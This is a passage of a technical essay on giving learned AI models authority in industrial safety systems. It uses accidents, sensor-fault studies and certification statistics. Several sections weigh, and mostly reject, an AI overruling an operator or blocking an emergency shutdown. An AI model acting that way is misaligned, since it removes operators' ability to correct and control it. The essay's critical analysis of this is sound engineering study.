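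The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the emergency cooling had stayed on in the early stages. This strongly supports the claim that a safeguard should sometimes be able to resist the operator. The operators were trained, had time to act and acted deliberately, but they had misinterpreted their instruments. A rule requiring their consent would have given them another chance to make the same mistake.

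The accident does not show that an AI would have done better. A fixed pressure limit, not a learned model, started the pumps. A model would also have received some of the same misleading information. A control panel light went out when the relief valve was ordered to close, even though the valve had stuck open, and a model trained to rely on that light could have missed the leak too.

People also stopped the leak. More than two hours after the accident began, a recently arrived supervisor suggested closing another valve on the same line. This fits Wen's idea that someone outside the conflict should settle it, though the suggestion came far too late to save the core.

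A single accident cannot show how often automation is right when it disagrees with an operator. The automation was wrong in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, where a faulty sensor reading caused it to push the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

### Why speed alone does not justify a learned model

Most of this evidence supports fast automatic action, which fixed logic can usually provide. A conventional trip responds to high pressure faster than any operator. A fixed rule could have protected the reactor at Three Mile Island, for example by keeping the emergency pumps running until the water was a set number of degrees below its boiling point. An automated well control system can work from fixed limits on flow. Anyone who wants to give a learned model this authority has to show that it recognises dangers such rules would miss, and does so reliably enough to overrule a person.

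The best argument for a learned model is that some problems are too varied for fixed rules. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) points out that once a plant leaves its normal range, the only automatic responses are alarms and trips. The operator has to handle everything between an alarm and a trip by combining many kinds of evidence. Stopping the plant carries its own risk, because safety incidents are concentrated in startups and shutdowns. An AI that could correct the problem early might prevent both the accident and the shutdown.

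*OperAItor* (2026) describes agents based on large language models that interpret alarms, look up procedures and turn a recovery plan into commands an operator could give. Its central question is how to decide whether a proposed action is suitable to carry out. One method is to examine how the process would behave after the action, and another is to have a second language model judge the proposal. A company would need a convincing answer before letting the AI act on its own, and a stronger one before letting it act against the operator's wishes.

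Even with such an answer, the AI would not need authority over everything. It could have priority for one action in a particular situation, such as keeping the reactor's feed closed until the temperature has fallen for ten minutes. Engineers can examine such a limited power much more easily than a general right to overrule the operator.

### Blocking an operator's own shutdown command

So far the AI has mostly started or maintained protective actions. The power to refuse an operator's order for an emergency shutdown would be much stronger.

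Hard protection is not a precedent for letting an AI block an operator's shutdown order. In the lane-change example, the computer keeps the car in a safe state when the driver is about to leave it. The equivalent in a plant is to stop an operator from reopening the separator's inlet while the pressure is too high. Conventional interlocks, fixed rules that make one action depend on another, already refuse some commands of this kind. An operator who orders a shutdown is usually trying to reach a safe state, so blocking the order would keep the plant in the more dangerous one.

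Neither Inagaki and Sheridan nor Wen defends an AI that blocks an operator's emergency shutdown. Harel comes closest to a general defence of overriding people in *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design*, a self-published article based on ship and aircraft accidents. He would allow automation to override a human decision only when immediate action is essential to prevent an accident. He does not apply this to an operator's shutdown command, and he notes that the accidents seem to teach conflicting lessons. In one, the automation did not carry out a pilot's command to climb, while in another, the autopilot disconnected itself and left confused pilots to fly the aircraft.

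One could still argue that AI should have the power to block an operator's commands. On a drilling rig, an operator who panics might disconnect from the well in the wrong order and leave it unsealed. An AI that detected the mistake could prevent a disaster by refusing the command. But if engineers know the correct sequence, a fixed interlock can enforce it. If they do not, there is little reason to trust a model that has probably never encountered the situation either.

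Soft protection would be a less dangerous compromise. The AI could warn the operator that the shutdown looks hazardous and require a second press of the button before the plant shuts down. In a real emergency, this would delay the shutdown by a second or two. In Norway, the independent offshore pushbutton would still have to work without that delay.

A command's name does not always show whether the command is protective. At Three Mile Island, the operators' mistake was to switch off a pump, and a system that only checks whether equipment is starting or stopping might classify that as a shutdown. A rule that the AI may never block a shutdown therefore has to specify which actions count as shutdowns. These would include stopping the feed to an overheating reactor, but not stopping its emergency cooling.

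An AI that wrongly blocks a shutdown also stops the operator from protecting against hazards that no instrument has detected, such as a gas leak that only a person has smelled. The operator may have no way to get the shutdown accepted before the gas reaches an ignition source.

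## Whether an AI safeguard can tell that its measurements are wrong

An operator who smells gas can act even if no instrument has detected it. An AI safeguard has only instrument readings, some of which will be wrong, so its authority over a shutdown should depend partly on whether it can identify the wrong ones.

### How a wrong reading reaches a model

A missing reading is usually easier to handle than a wrong one. When a signal disappears or leaves its normal range, a simple rule can raise an alarm or shut down the plant. A wrong value within the normal range, such as one from a stuck pressure sensor, does not trigger such a rule. Some data systems also hide missing readings by repeating the last value until a new one arrives.

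A blocked tube has a similar effect. Many pressure sensors connect to the vessel through a narrow tube. If ice, wax or dirt plugs the tube, the sensor measures the trapped pressure, and the reading may hardly change while the pressure in the vessel rises.

Slow drift is harder to notice because no single reading looks out of place. Suppose a sensor's reading falls 0.1 bar further below the true pressure every month. A model trained in January might flag the sensor by the end of the year. But if the company retrains the model every month on recent data, the model learns each month's error as part of normal operation.

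If a sensor has been miscalibrated since before the model's training data was collected, the model has never received a correct reading from it. The model may still predict the sensor's readings well, because the error is constant. When a technician corrects the calibration, the model may treat the correct readings as a fault.

Level gauges that assume a certain liquid density can also mislead a model, even though nothing in them has broken.

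Late data can also cause errors in a model's output. If the pressure is rising by 0.5 bar per second and the reading arrives four seconds late, the model uses a value that is 2 bar too low. It may also combine an old pressure reading with an up-to-date flow reading, although the two values never occurred together in the plant.

Finally, an attacker may falsify readings. Comparing sensors offers less protection against this than against ordinary faults, because an attacker may try to make the false readings consistent with each other. CISA adds that gathering a plant's operating data in one place for an AI creates another risk, because attackers could use the data to plan more targeted damage.

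Wrong readings contributed to three well-documented accidents. Each shows what information an AI safeguard would have had, although none of them involved machine learning.

### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a 52-metre distillation tower and pumped liquid in for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower overfilled, and flammable liquid poured from a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The level reading was falling while the tower filled, and *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), by the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, explains why.

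The level transmitter covered only 1.5 metres near the bottom of the tower. It measured the buoyant force on a body hanging in the liquid. Once the body was fully submerged, adding liquid did not increase the force, and the reading depended only on the liquid's density. The transmitter was calibrated for a liquid 0.8 times as dense as water. As the furnace heated the liquid, its density fell to about 0.55 times that of water, so the reading fell too.

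| Time | Transmitter reading | Level it implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

Nobody had updated the transmitter's data sheet since 1975, when the tower processed a different liquid. The instruments that might have exposed the error had failed. A separate high-level switch should have sounded an alarm at 2.4 metres, but worn parts had probably jammed it. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, was too dirty to see through. Operators had reported that the transmitter and the sight glass needed repair, but supervisors decided to start the unit anyway.

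A model that relied on the transmitter would have been misled just as the operators were. If it had also received measurements of the flows into and out of the tower, it might have detected that liquid was entering and none was leaving, which is inconsistent with a falling level. But a fixed rule that subtracted one flow from the other could also have detected this. The CSB criticised the control display for not giving operators adequate information about the imbalance.

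The tower had no automatic device to stop the feed when the level was too high. Suppose it had had one, with its own working sensor, and an AI could block trips it judged to be spurious. The AI could easily have blocked the trip that was needed, because the existing level reading had been within range and falling for almost two hours. The accident is therefore a strong argument against letting an AI delay or block a trip. It gives some support to letting an AI start one, provided that the AI uses the flows as well as the level.

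### Buncefield, 2005

Less than nine months later, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. *Buncefield*, the official account by the Competent Authority, Britain's regulators of major hazards, describes how two separate protections failed.

At 03:05 on 11 December, the tank's gauge stuck. Petrol kept flowing in, but the level on the control-room screen stopped rising. Staff relied on the system's three high-level alarms to control the filling, but none sounded because all three used the stuck gauge.

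An independent switch near the top of the tank should then have closed the valves. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the company that installed it apparently thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering and left it off. The tank overflowed at about 05:37, two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded, injuring over 40 people.

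Again, a simple rule could have caught the fault, because the level in a tank should rise during filling. The Competent Authority notes that later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed. A paper hosted by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes a similar function that the depot already had, which compared the actual movement in a tank with the movement operators had entered as expected. Apparently nobody had set this up correctly for the tank that overflowed.

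An AI would have needed suitable data to make the same comparison. The supervisors could not see the flow rate in the pipeline filling the tank, and did not know that it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres per hour shortly before the explosion. A model connected only to the control room's systems would not have received the flow rate either.

An AI safeguard would also have needed a working way to stop the flow. The screen showed a red emergency stop button, but nobody had connected it to the valves. Even an AI with full authority to shut down the pipeline could not have stopped the flow unless engineers had built and tested a separate connection.

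The gauge had stuck 14 times in the three months or so before the accident. An AI that stopped the filling each time would have done so about 50 times a year, and managers might well have disconnected it. Or they might finally have replaced the gauge, which would have been better than adding any AI.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, engineers had replaced an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, and the check after installation did not reveal this.

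An automatic function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when the measured angle was too high. The pilots could reverse this with switches on the control column, but MCAS could act again five seconds later, and it did so repeatedly. Near the end of the flight, the co-pilot was pulling with a force equal to the weight of 47 kilograms and could not hold altitude.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, and their readings differed by about 21 degrees throughout the flight. MCAS used only one. Indonesian investigators found that relying on one sensor made MCAS vulnerable to a wrong reading, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. They also found that an alert for disagreement between the sensors was not working. In March 2019, a second 737 MAX with a wrong angle-of-attack reading crashed in Ethiopia.

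Comparing the two readings would have shown that one was wrong, but not which one. The safe response for MCAS would have been to stop acting, but for a high-pressure trip on the separator it would usually be to close the inlet valve.

An AI that can only start a shutdown does limited harm if one sensor is wrong, because the separator stops once and stays stopped. MCAS is a closer parallel to an AI that can override the operator while the process keeps running. Such an AI could respond to one bad sensor with a series of harmful actions. If a company granted that authority at all, the AI would need at least two independent measurements, a limit on how often it could repeat an action, and an off switch that works independently of the AI.

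The off switch alone is not enough. On the aircraft's previous flight, with the same faulty sensor, the crew stopped MCAS by switching off the motor it used, and landed safely. But they needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to work out what was happening. Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would respond within about three seconds, and had not included a false sensor reading in its simulator tests of unwanted MCAS activation.

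### Three transmitters and one wrong reference

Suppose the separator has three pressure transmitters, each with a PFD of 0.01, and uses two-out-of-three voting. The trip fails if two transmitters are out of action at once. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of this happening by coincidence is about

3 × 0.01² = 0.0003.

Now assume that 5% of each transmitter's failures have a cause that disables all three, close to the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's 6% for a pair of sensors. This adds

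0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005,

for a total of 0.0008. The three transmitters are about twelve times as reliable as one, whereas coincidence alone would have made them 33 times as reliable.

Buying better transmitters of the same kind reduces the total, but shared causes then make up more of it. If each transmitter had a PFD of 0.005, coincidence would contribute 0.000075 and shared causes 0.00025, which would raise the shared part from about 63% of the total to 77%.

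If a technician calibrates all three transmitters against the same wrong reference, redundancy gives no protection. The transmitters agree, which makes the wrong value more convincing to a person or a model. At Texas City, three transmitters of the same type, all calibrated from the 1975 data sheet, would each have shown about 78% while the tower overflowed.

Using different types of instrument helps only if they do not depend on the same assumption. Level gauges that work from back pressure assume a value for the liquid's density, but a radar gauge does not, because it measures the distance to the surface.

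### Finding a faulty sensor by comparison

A learned model can do more than a vote because it can compare instruments that measure different things. *Car Sensors Health Monitoring by Verification Based on Autoencoder and Random Forest* (2025) gives a simple example from outside the process industries. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the sensor readings into a smaller set of numbers and then reconstructs the readings from those numbers. To do this, the network has to learn how the sensors relate to one another. If a sensor's actual reading is far from its reconstructed value, that sensor may be faulty.

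The network used readings from the 20 most closely related sensors in a car to account for about 88% of the variation in the throttle position sensor's voltage. The remaining 12% means a typical error of about a third of the sensor's normal spread, so a bias smaller than that could stay hidden for some time.

The threshold for declaring a fault is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and detecting real faults. The study based its threshold on the standard deviation of the network's errors, which it assumed to follow a normal distribution. If a plant set the threshold at one standard deviation, about a third of the readings from a healthy sensor would exceed it. At three standard deviations, only about 0.27% would, but with one reading per second, each sensor would still produce more than 200 false alarms a day. Averaging many readings reduces false alarms but delays the detection of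 real faults.

An older statistical method can show the extent of a sensor fault better than a newer technique. *Machine Learning-Based Anomaly Detection of Correlated Sensor Data* (2025) used simulations to compare an autoencoder, the newer technique, with principal component analysis, which looks for linear relationships. One test replaced some of a sensor's readings with zeros. The autoencoder was sensitive to the fault but responded about equally to both replacement rates tested, while the older method's measure of abnormality grew in proportion to the share of readings lost.

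Comparing measurements to find a faulty sensor assumes that the normal relationships between them still hold, but a real emergency can break those relationships too. Suppose more liquid flows into a vessel than out of it, but the measured level does not rise. The gauge may have stuck, as at Buncefield, or the vessel may be leaking. A model trained to find faulty sensors might misclassify a leak as a gauge fault.

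Whether the AI can tell that its measurements are wrong matters much less if it can only start a shutdown. Stopping the inflow is the safe response whether the gauge has stuck or the vessel is leaking, so the AI does not have to know which has happened. An AI that can block a trip would need to tell the two apart.

A model can also learn to rely too heavily on a sensor that later becomes inaccurate. If a level transmitter was accurate throughout the training period, the model may give its readings a lot of weight and the flow measurements little. Engineers can counter this by adding artificial faults to the training data, but they have to decide which faults to add.

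### Experiments with faulty inputs

*Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) tested a diagnostic system on faults that were not in its training data. The system raises an alarm when the readings look wrong and then chooses among five types of fault, but it can withhold a diagnosis when it is uncertain.

The researchers tested the system on three unfamiliar kinds of fault without retraining it. In the first, a sensor's error varied with the load on the engine. In the second, a reading stuck at a value one standard deviation above or below its usual median. In the third, two sensors were wrong at once, one reading 1.5 standard deviations too high and the other 1.5 too low. Each test contained 3,150 groups of data.

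| Unfamiliar fault | Groups that raised an alarm | Groups given a familiar but wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Error that varied with engine load | 3,150 | 3,103 (98.5%) |
| Stuck reading | 3,150 | 2,840 (90.2%) |
| Two sensors wrong at once | 3,150 | 3,094 (98.2%) |

The system detected every fault but misdiagnosed nearly all of them. It had no category for these faults, so it could not have identified them correctly. It could have withheld a diagnosis, but it rarely did.

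These were fairly large errors on vehicle sensors, and a slow drift in a plant would start much smaller. Even so, the results suggest that a plant could use the alarm to send a technician or, where stopping is safe, to start a shutdown. The plant should not let the diagnosis decide which sensor the safety logic ignores, because ignoring a sensor that correctly reads high can prevent a needed shutdown.

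Protection systems in electricity grids have to identify a fault and disconnect the affected line within a fraction of a second. *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues, 2025) examines how faulty inputs affect that decision. It simulates sensor outages, less frequent measurements and brief losses of communication, all conditions in which a protection model has to remain reliable.

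*A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2026) found that a model's accuracy on clean data did not predict how well it performed with degraded measurements. Both the ranking of the models and the most damaging type of degradation varied by task. A company therefore cannot assume that the AI safeguard with the highest accuracy on good plant data will also perform best on bad data. The study had not yet run the same tests on conventional protection, so it does not show whether learned models handle bad measurements better or worse than fixed rules.

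*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) measures how much sensor faults worsen a model's forecasts. It adds noise, drift, stuck readings or gaps, one fault at a time, to the past data the model uses and leaves the true outcome unchanged, so any increase in forecasting error comes from the fault. But the benchmark doesn't test what happens when the model's output changes the process, so a model could do well on it and still be dangerous in control of a valve. On the separator, for example, a controller with a falsely low pressure reading might close the gas outlet, which would raise the real pressure and alter the other measurements.

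### An AI that reads the safety system's own sensors

A company might want to give its AI readings from the SIS sensors, because technicians test them regularly. The AI would then not be an independent layer of protection, even if a one-way data connection kept faults in the AI from affecting the trip. Wen points out that biased sensor data bias a model from the start.

The three transmitters show how large the error can be. Suppose an AI reads all three and catches nine out of ten cases in which two have failed by coincidence, but none of those in which a shared cause makes all three agree on a wrong value. The chance that the sensors mislead both the trip and the AI is

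0.0003 × 0.1 + 0.0005 = 0.00053.

If the company treated the AI as an independent layer with a PFD of 0.1, it would multiply 0.0008 by 0.1 and get 0.00008, which is too low by a factor of almost seven.

Something similar happened at Texas City without any AI. According to the CSB, a safety review of the unit concluded that the tower could not credibly overfill, citing its level transmitter and alarm. Yet BP did not list these instruments as safety-critical, and the CSB found no record of any work on the transmitter in the five years before the accident.

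The process control system's sensors are no better a source, because a fault in one of them may start the accident. To count as independent, the AI would need measurements that neither the control system nor the trip system depends on for that hazard. If the hazard is an overfilling tower and both systems rely on level gauges, the AI could use separate flow meters on the inlet and outlet that technicians calibrate against a different reference.

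## Whether a model can learn emergencies that almost never happen

Even with accurate instruments, a model can only recognise an emergency if its training has prepared it for one. In a plant, "biased training data" means records that misrepresent the conditions the model will face, especially the emergencies it is supposed to detect.

### What a plant's records leave out

A well-run plant spends nearly all its time in normal operation. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, divided the records of a real test loop of hot liquid sodium into 2,796 segments. Steady operation accounted for 96.4% of them and transitions for 3.4%. None were startups, shutdowns or periods of trouble. A model trained on those records would have no examples of startup, the phase in which the Texas City tower overflowed.

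The plant's other safeguards also keep the records from showing how an emergency would have ended. When the separator's pressure passes the limit, the trip closes the inlet valve, so nobody learns whether the vessel would have burst. In the data, a trip that prevented an accident can look much like a spurious one.

Good operators cause a less obvious bias. Suppose a certain combination of cooling flow and temperature occurred 20 times in the cooled reactor, and operators cut the feed in time 19 times. A model trained on the outcomes would learn that the combination leads to trouble only one time in twenty. If operators then paid less attention because they had the model, the combination would be much more dangerous than the model's estimate.

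Near misses could fill some of the gaps, but someone has to label them. *3W Dataset 2.0.0* (Vargas, Melo Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of oil-well records from the Brazilian company Petrobras. Experts labelled each moment in the records as normal or as part of a particular problem, and they also needed an "unknown" label. Most plants do not have a team of experts to go through old data, and an operator who fixed a problem in two minutes may never have written it down.

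Data from another unit or season can mislead a model too. A model trained on records from winter, when the cooling water was cold, might accept a cooling flow that is too low for July. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, warns that a learned algorithm inherits the imperfections of its data.

An impressive accuracy figure can hide all of this. Suppose a company tests a model on 10,000 hourly records, ten of which come just before an emergency. A model that always answers "normal" is right 9,990 times, so its accuracy is 99.9%, yet it misses every emergency. Researchers therefore usually report recall, the share of real faults that the model detects, and precision, the share of its alarms that are real. The F1 score combines the two:

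F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1, and the model that always answers "normal" scores 0.

### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

If a plant has too few emergencies, engineers can simulate some. The best-known simulation is the Tennessee Eastman process, which Downs and Vogel based on a real industrial process in 1993. According to *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026), it has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, which turn four reactants into two products. Researchers usually work with 52 variables, recorded every three minutes, and about 20 faults. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) lists the faults as sudden steps in a process variable, random variation, a slow change in reaction speed, sticking valves, and several faults of unidentified type.

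Models do very well on some of these faults. *LaplaceDiag* (2026) identified the affected valve in 248 of 249 evaluations of one fault and in all 249 of another. However, the evaluations ran three versions of the model on the same 83 recordings, and each diagnosis used 19 hours of data. That may be fast enough for planning a repair, but an emergency shutdown requires a diagnosis much sooner.

High scores on the benchmark can also be misleading. In the test runs used in *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring*, the fault begins after 8 hours and lasts for the remaining 40. A detector that sounded an alarm at every reading would be useless, but it would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.83, for an F1 score of 0.91. The best method in that study scored lower, at 0.896, although it kept false alarms low. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) cites a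 case in which an untrained neural network scored above 0.93.

### Results from real plants

Hartung and colleagues tested 30 detection methods, 26 of them based on deep learning, on data from a small distillation plant at the Technical University of Munich. Some faults occurred naturally, including clogging, overheating and operator mistakes, and the researchers caused others on purpose.

| Data | Average F1 score | Best F1 score |
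|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Eastman simulation | 0.859 | 0.911 |
| Real plant, fuel-related chemicals (OME) | 0.629 | 0.718 |
| Real plant, butanol and water | 0.538 | 0.624 |
| Real plant, water only | 0.428 | 0.531 |

Hartung and colleagues give three reasons for the difference. Real faults usually develop gradually, whereas the simulated ones often start with a sudden step. Real sensors were 5 to 20 times noisier. And the control system hides a fault by compensating for it. If a cooler is slowly clogging, for example, the controller opens the cooling valve further and the temperature stays normal, so the fault first appears in the valve position.

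Even these scores are probably too optimistic for a working plant. The researchers removed startups and shutdowns, and faults made up 25% to 41% of the test data. A detector with a precision and recall of 0.72 on data in which 36% of readings were faulty would raise an alarm on about 16% of normal readings. In a plant where only one reading in a thousand was faulty, more than 99% of the same detector's alarms would be false. The company could raise the alarm threshold, but the detector would then miss more faults.

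In a related project, Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap. Their paper, *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods*, reports that methods with excellent results on Tennessee Eastman gave "only very poor results" in preliminary tests on a laboratory column. The researchers were able to run 119 experiments on this column, many with deliberate faults, because it is a small glass apparatus with a two-litre vessel.

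Arweiler and colleagues also note that chemical companies have plenty of process data but rarely share it. A company might therefore train a better model than academic researchers can. *NoBOOM* (Wagner, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) has begun to make such data public, with labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF. But a company's private records also cover mostly normal operation, so adding more of them improves a model's grasp of normal operation far more than its grasp of emergencies.

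### Better simulations

A simulation that follows the physics of a particular plant should produce more realistic faults than a general benchmark. *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* (2026) fitted a model of a laboratory distillation column to one real experiment and then used it to simulate others. It paired simulated and real data for 115 experiments, but these included only 36 of the 71 confirmed anomalies. It left for later work the test of whether a detector trained on the combined data performs better.

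*FactoryNet* (2026) found that a model trained in an uncalibrated simulation could often identify which step of a task a real robot was performing, with about three quarters of the accuracy of a model trained on real data. For detecting faults, the simulation gave no detectable benefit. Calibrating it with real examples of one fault on one robot allowed a model to detect that fault on that robot, but not on a second one. Models trained on real faults also did little better than chance on types of fault absent from their training data. A chemical plant is very different from a robot, but a company would have the same difficulty, because calibrating a simulated emergency well requires data from a real one.

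For events that are both rare and hard to simulate, Petrobras experts drew by hand how they expected the pressures and temperatures to change. Vargas and colleagues keep these hand-drawn examples separate from the real and simulated ones. The drawings are a reasonable way to pass on experience, but a model trained on them learns what the experts expect an emergency to look like. If the experts can describe the pattern that precisely, engineers may be able to program it as a fixed rule.

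### Learning only what is normal

Another approach is to train the model on normal data alone, with no examples of emergencies. The model raises an alarm when current readings differ too much from what it has learned. In principle, it could detect a fault that nobody has imagined.

Unusual readings are not always dangerous. A plant may produce them because it is making a new product, running at half capacity or starting up after maintenance. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that a detector trained in one operating mode may not work in another. Adding the other modes to the training data makes the detector accept a wider range of readings as normal, so a fault in one mode may look like ordinary operation in another. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) calls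 this kind of weakness a "blind spot" and studies it on versions of Tennessee Eastman that make the two products in different proportions.

A detector that works well at one plant may not work well at another. Blakely applied the same seven types of artificial disturbance to data from the Tennessee Eastman simulation and the real sodium loop, training each detector on normal data from the facility where it was tested. Blakely allowed the detectors to raise false alarms on 0.1% of readings, or about three a day. For a drifting sensor, the best neural network flagged all the affected readings in the simulation but only 10% of them in the sodium loop. Simpler statistical methods flagged all of them in both.

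The two facilities run different processes, so the simulation may not be the only cause of the difference. The detectors ranked somewhat similarly at both, which suggests that a company can use a test done elsewhere to help choose a detector, but not to predict how many faults it will miss.

Blakely's results also conflict with those of Hartung and colleagues, who found that the best deep-learning methods outperformed the simpler ones on real faults. Blakely expects learned models to have more of an advantage in plants that often start up, shut down or change products, but could not test this because the sodium loop's records contained almost none of those conditions.

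### Why performance falls after commissioning

A model that passes its tests can get worse without anyone changing it, because the plant changes and the training data no longer fully match it. A refinery may switch to crude oil from another field, pumps wear out, and deposits build up in heat exchangers. Operators may adopt a procedure that fills a vessel faster than before.

Niclas Flehmig and Mary Ann Lundteigen of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology have studied this problem in safety systems. In the 2024 presentation by Myklebust and colleagues, Flehmig listed causes of problems in operation, including missing data, unusual events and changes to the software that supplies the model's inputs. A later chapter, *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025), distinguishes two kinds of change in the data.

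In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answers stay the same. In summer, for instance, the cooling water is warmer, but the reactor still becomes dangerous at the same temperature. A well-trained model may cope with this. In a semantic shift, the right answers change as well. If a new catalyst speeds up the reaction, a temperature that used to be safe may now be too high. An ordinary model then needs retraining.

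A company can install a second program that checks whether the inputs resemble the model's training data. But Flehmig and colleagues report that many such programs respond more strongly to covariate shifts than to semantic ones, so they may raise alarms all summer and miss a new catalyst. The researchers propose showing the operator both the alarm and an explanation of how the AI is responding. They acknowledge that this works only when there is time to deliberate, and they have not yet tested it extensively.

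*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* describes a design for refuelling ships with hydrogen that limits the damage drift can do. A model forecasts how a leak will spread, and a monitor warns the operator when the model's inputs are unfamiliar. A separate ESD system with no AI meets its required SIL on its own and shuts down the refuelling if a sensor detects a flammable concentration. If drift makes the forecasts worthless, the site loses some early warning but keeps its automatic shutdown.

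### Retraining and certification

Retraining a model to correct drift produces a different model from the one an assessor approved. Myklebust and colleagues would send a retrained model back through the relevant stages of the safety lifecycle, including testing. Flehmig suggests retraining offline, under human control, and replacing the old model only once the new one has been verified.

Evidence from past operation is even harder to keep. As *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) explains, the statistical method in IEC 61508 counts previous use only of exactly the same software. Retraining changes the model's parameters, so a strict assessor would restart the count. If a plant has one emergency every ten years and retrains its model every year, about nine out of ten versions will be replaced before handling an emergency.

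The model can also affect the data used to train its replacement. If it stops the reactor's feed early each time, the new records show how an emergency begins but not how it would have developed. After several rounds of retraining on recent data, the training set might no longer include the examples that made the model useful. Engineers can prevent this by permanently keeping records of past emergencies and testing every new version on them.

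Running the new version for a few months while disconnected from the valves would show roughly how often it trips needlessly, but would show very little about how often it would miss an emergency, because one probably wouldn't happen in that time.

### How many emergencies a proof requires

To be 95% confident from experience alone that a model's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below 0.01, a company would need to see it work on 299 independent demands in a row. A model with a PFD of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of working on *n* independent demands in a row, and for a PFD of 0.01 this chance first falls below 5% when *n* is 299.

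| PFD to be shown | SIL range it opens | Demands needed with no failure | Plant-years at one demand per ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | SIL 1 | 29 | 290 |
| Below 0.01 | SIL 2 | 299 | 2,990 |
| Below 0.001 | SIL 3 | 2,995 | 29,950 |

A single missed emergency would raise the middle figure from 299 to 473. A company with 100 plants could collect 299 demands in about 30 years, but only if all the plants used the same model without retraining it and had similar emergencies. The demands also have to be independent and representative. Simulating one blocked outlet 299 times at slightly different pressures would not show how the model responds to a runaway reaction.

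Conventional trips would not pass this test either, but engineers can assess them by using the failure rates of their parts and reading their logic. Neither method works well for a learned model, so much more of the evidence has to come from tests. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* describes this as an advantage because, if engineers could measure a model's failure probability, they would have a figure they usually lack for ordinary software.

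### Braband and Schäbe's statistical approach

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) propose a way to include such a probability in a safety assessment. Braband works for the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They argue that most machine learning is a complicated form of fitting a curve to points on a graph, so they say an assessor should ask, as a statistician would, whether the curve is the right kind, whether the data are representative, how to detect outliers, and how to measure the quality of the fit.

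Since any fitted model makes some errors, Braband and Schäbe would assign it part of the failure probability allowed for the whole safety function. At SIL 1, the function's total probability of failure on demand (PFD) may not exceed 0.1. In their example, the hardware and the AI algorithm each get 0.05. They split the algorithm's share equally between the errors the model is expected to make and the possibility that the training sample misrepresented the real situation. With less data, this second uncertainty grows, so fewer actual errors can be allowed.

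To show from experience that the algorithm's PFD is below this stricter limit of 0.05, a company would need 59 demands without a failure instead of 29.

Braband and Schäbe's worked example sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measurement with a known statistical distribution. They call the example academic and admit that even this case leads to complex mathematics. A model that reads twenty instruments in a changing plant is far harder to analyse. Braband and Schäbe also considered relying on past operation, but SIL 1 would require three million hours without a failure, which is more than 340 years for a single device.

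They see two ways to avoid the problem. A company can use AI only where its mistakes are not dangerous, or it can add a simpler conventional system that checks the AI's decisions and blocks dangerous ones. The second option suits a model that controls a process, but it is less helpful for a model meant to detect hazards that no fixed rule can describe. If that model fails to raise an alarm, there is no decision to block, and the simpler system cannot detect the hazard either.

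### How far simulation can supply the missing tests

A computer can simulate 2,995 emergencies far faster than any plant would experience them. These simulations are very useful for finding a model's weaknesses, since even one missed emergency in a realistic simulation gives engineers something to investigate.

Simulation is much harder to use as proof that a model is reliable. Suppose the simulated emergencies cover 95% of those that could really happen, and the model handles every one of them. If it fails on all the others, its PFD is 0.05. A million more simulations would not reduce that figure. To claim SIL 2, the company would have to show that its simulator covers more than 99% of real emergencies, weighted by how often they occur. Nobody can calculate that percentage with much confidence, because the missing emergencies are mostly ones that nobody thought of.

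How much this matters depends on the authority the company gives the model. If the model can only start a shutdown and the company claims no credit for it in the risk calculation, the company does not have to prove the model's probability of failure on demand (PFD).

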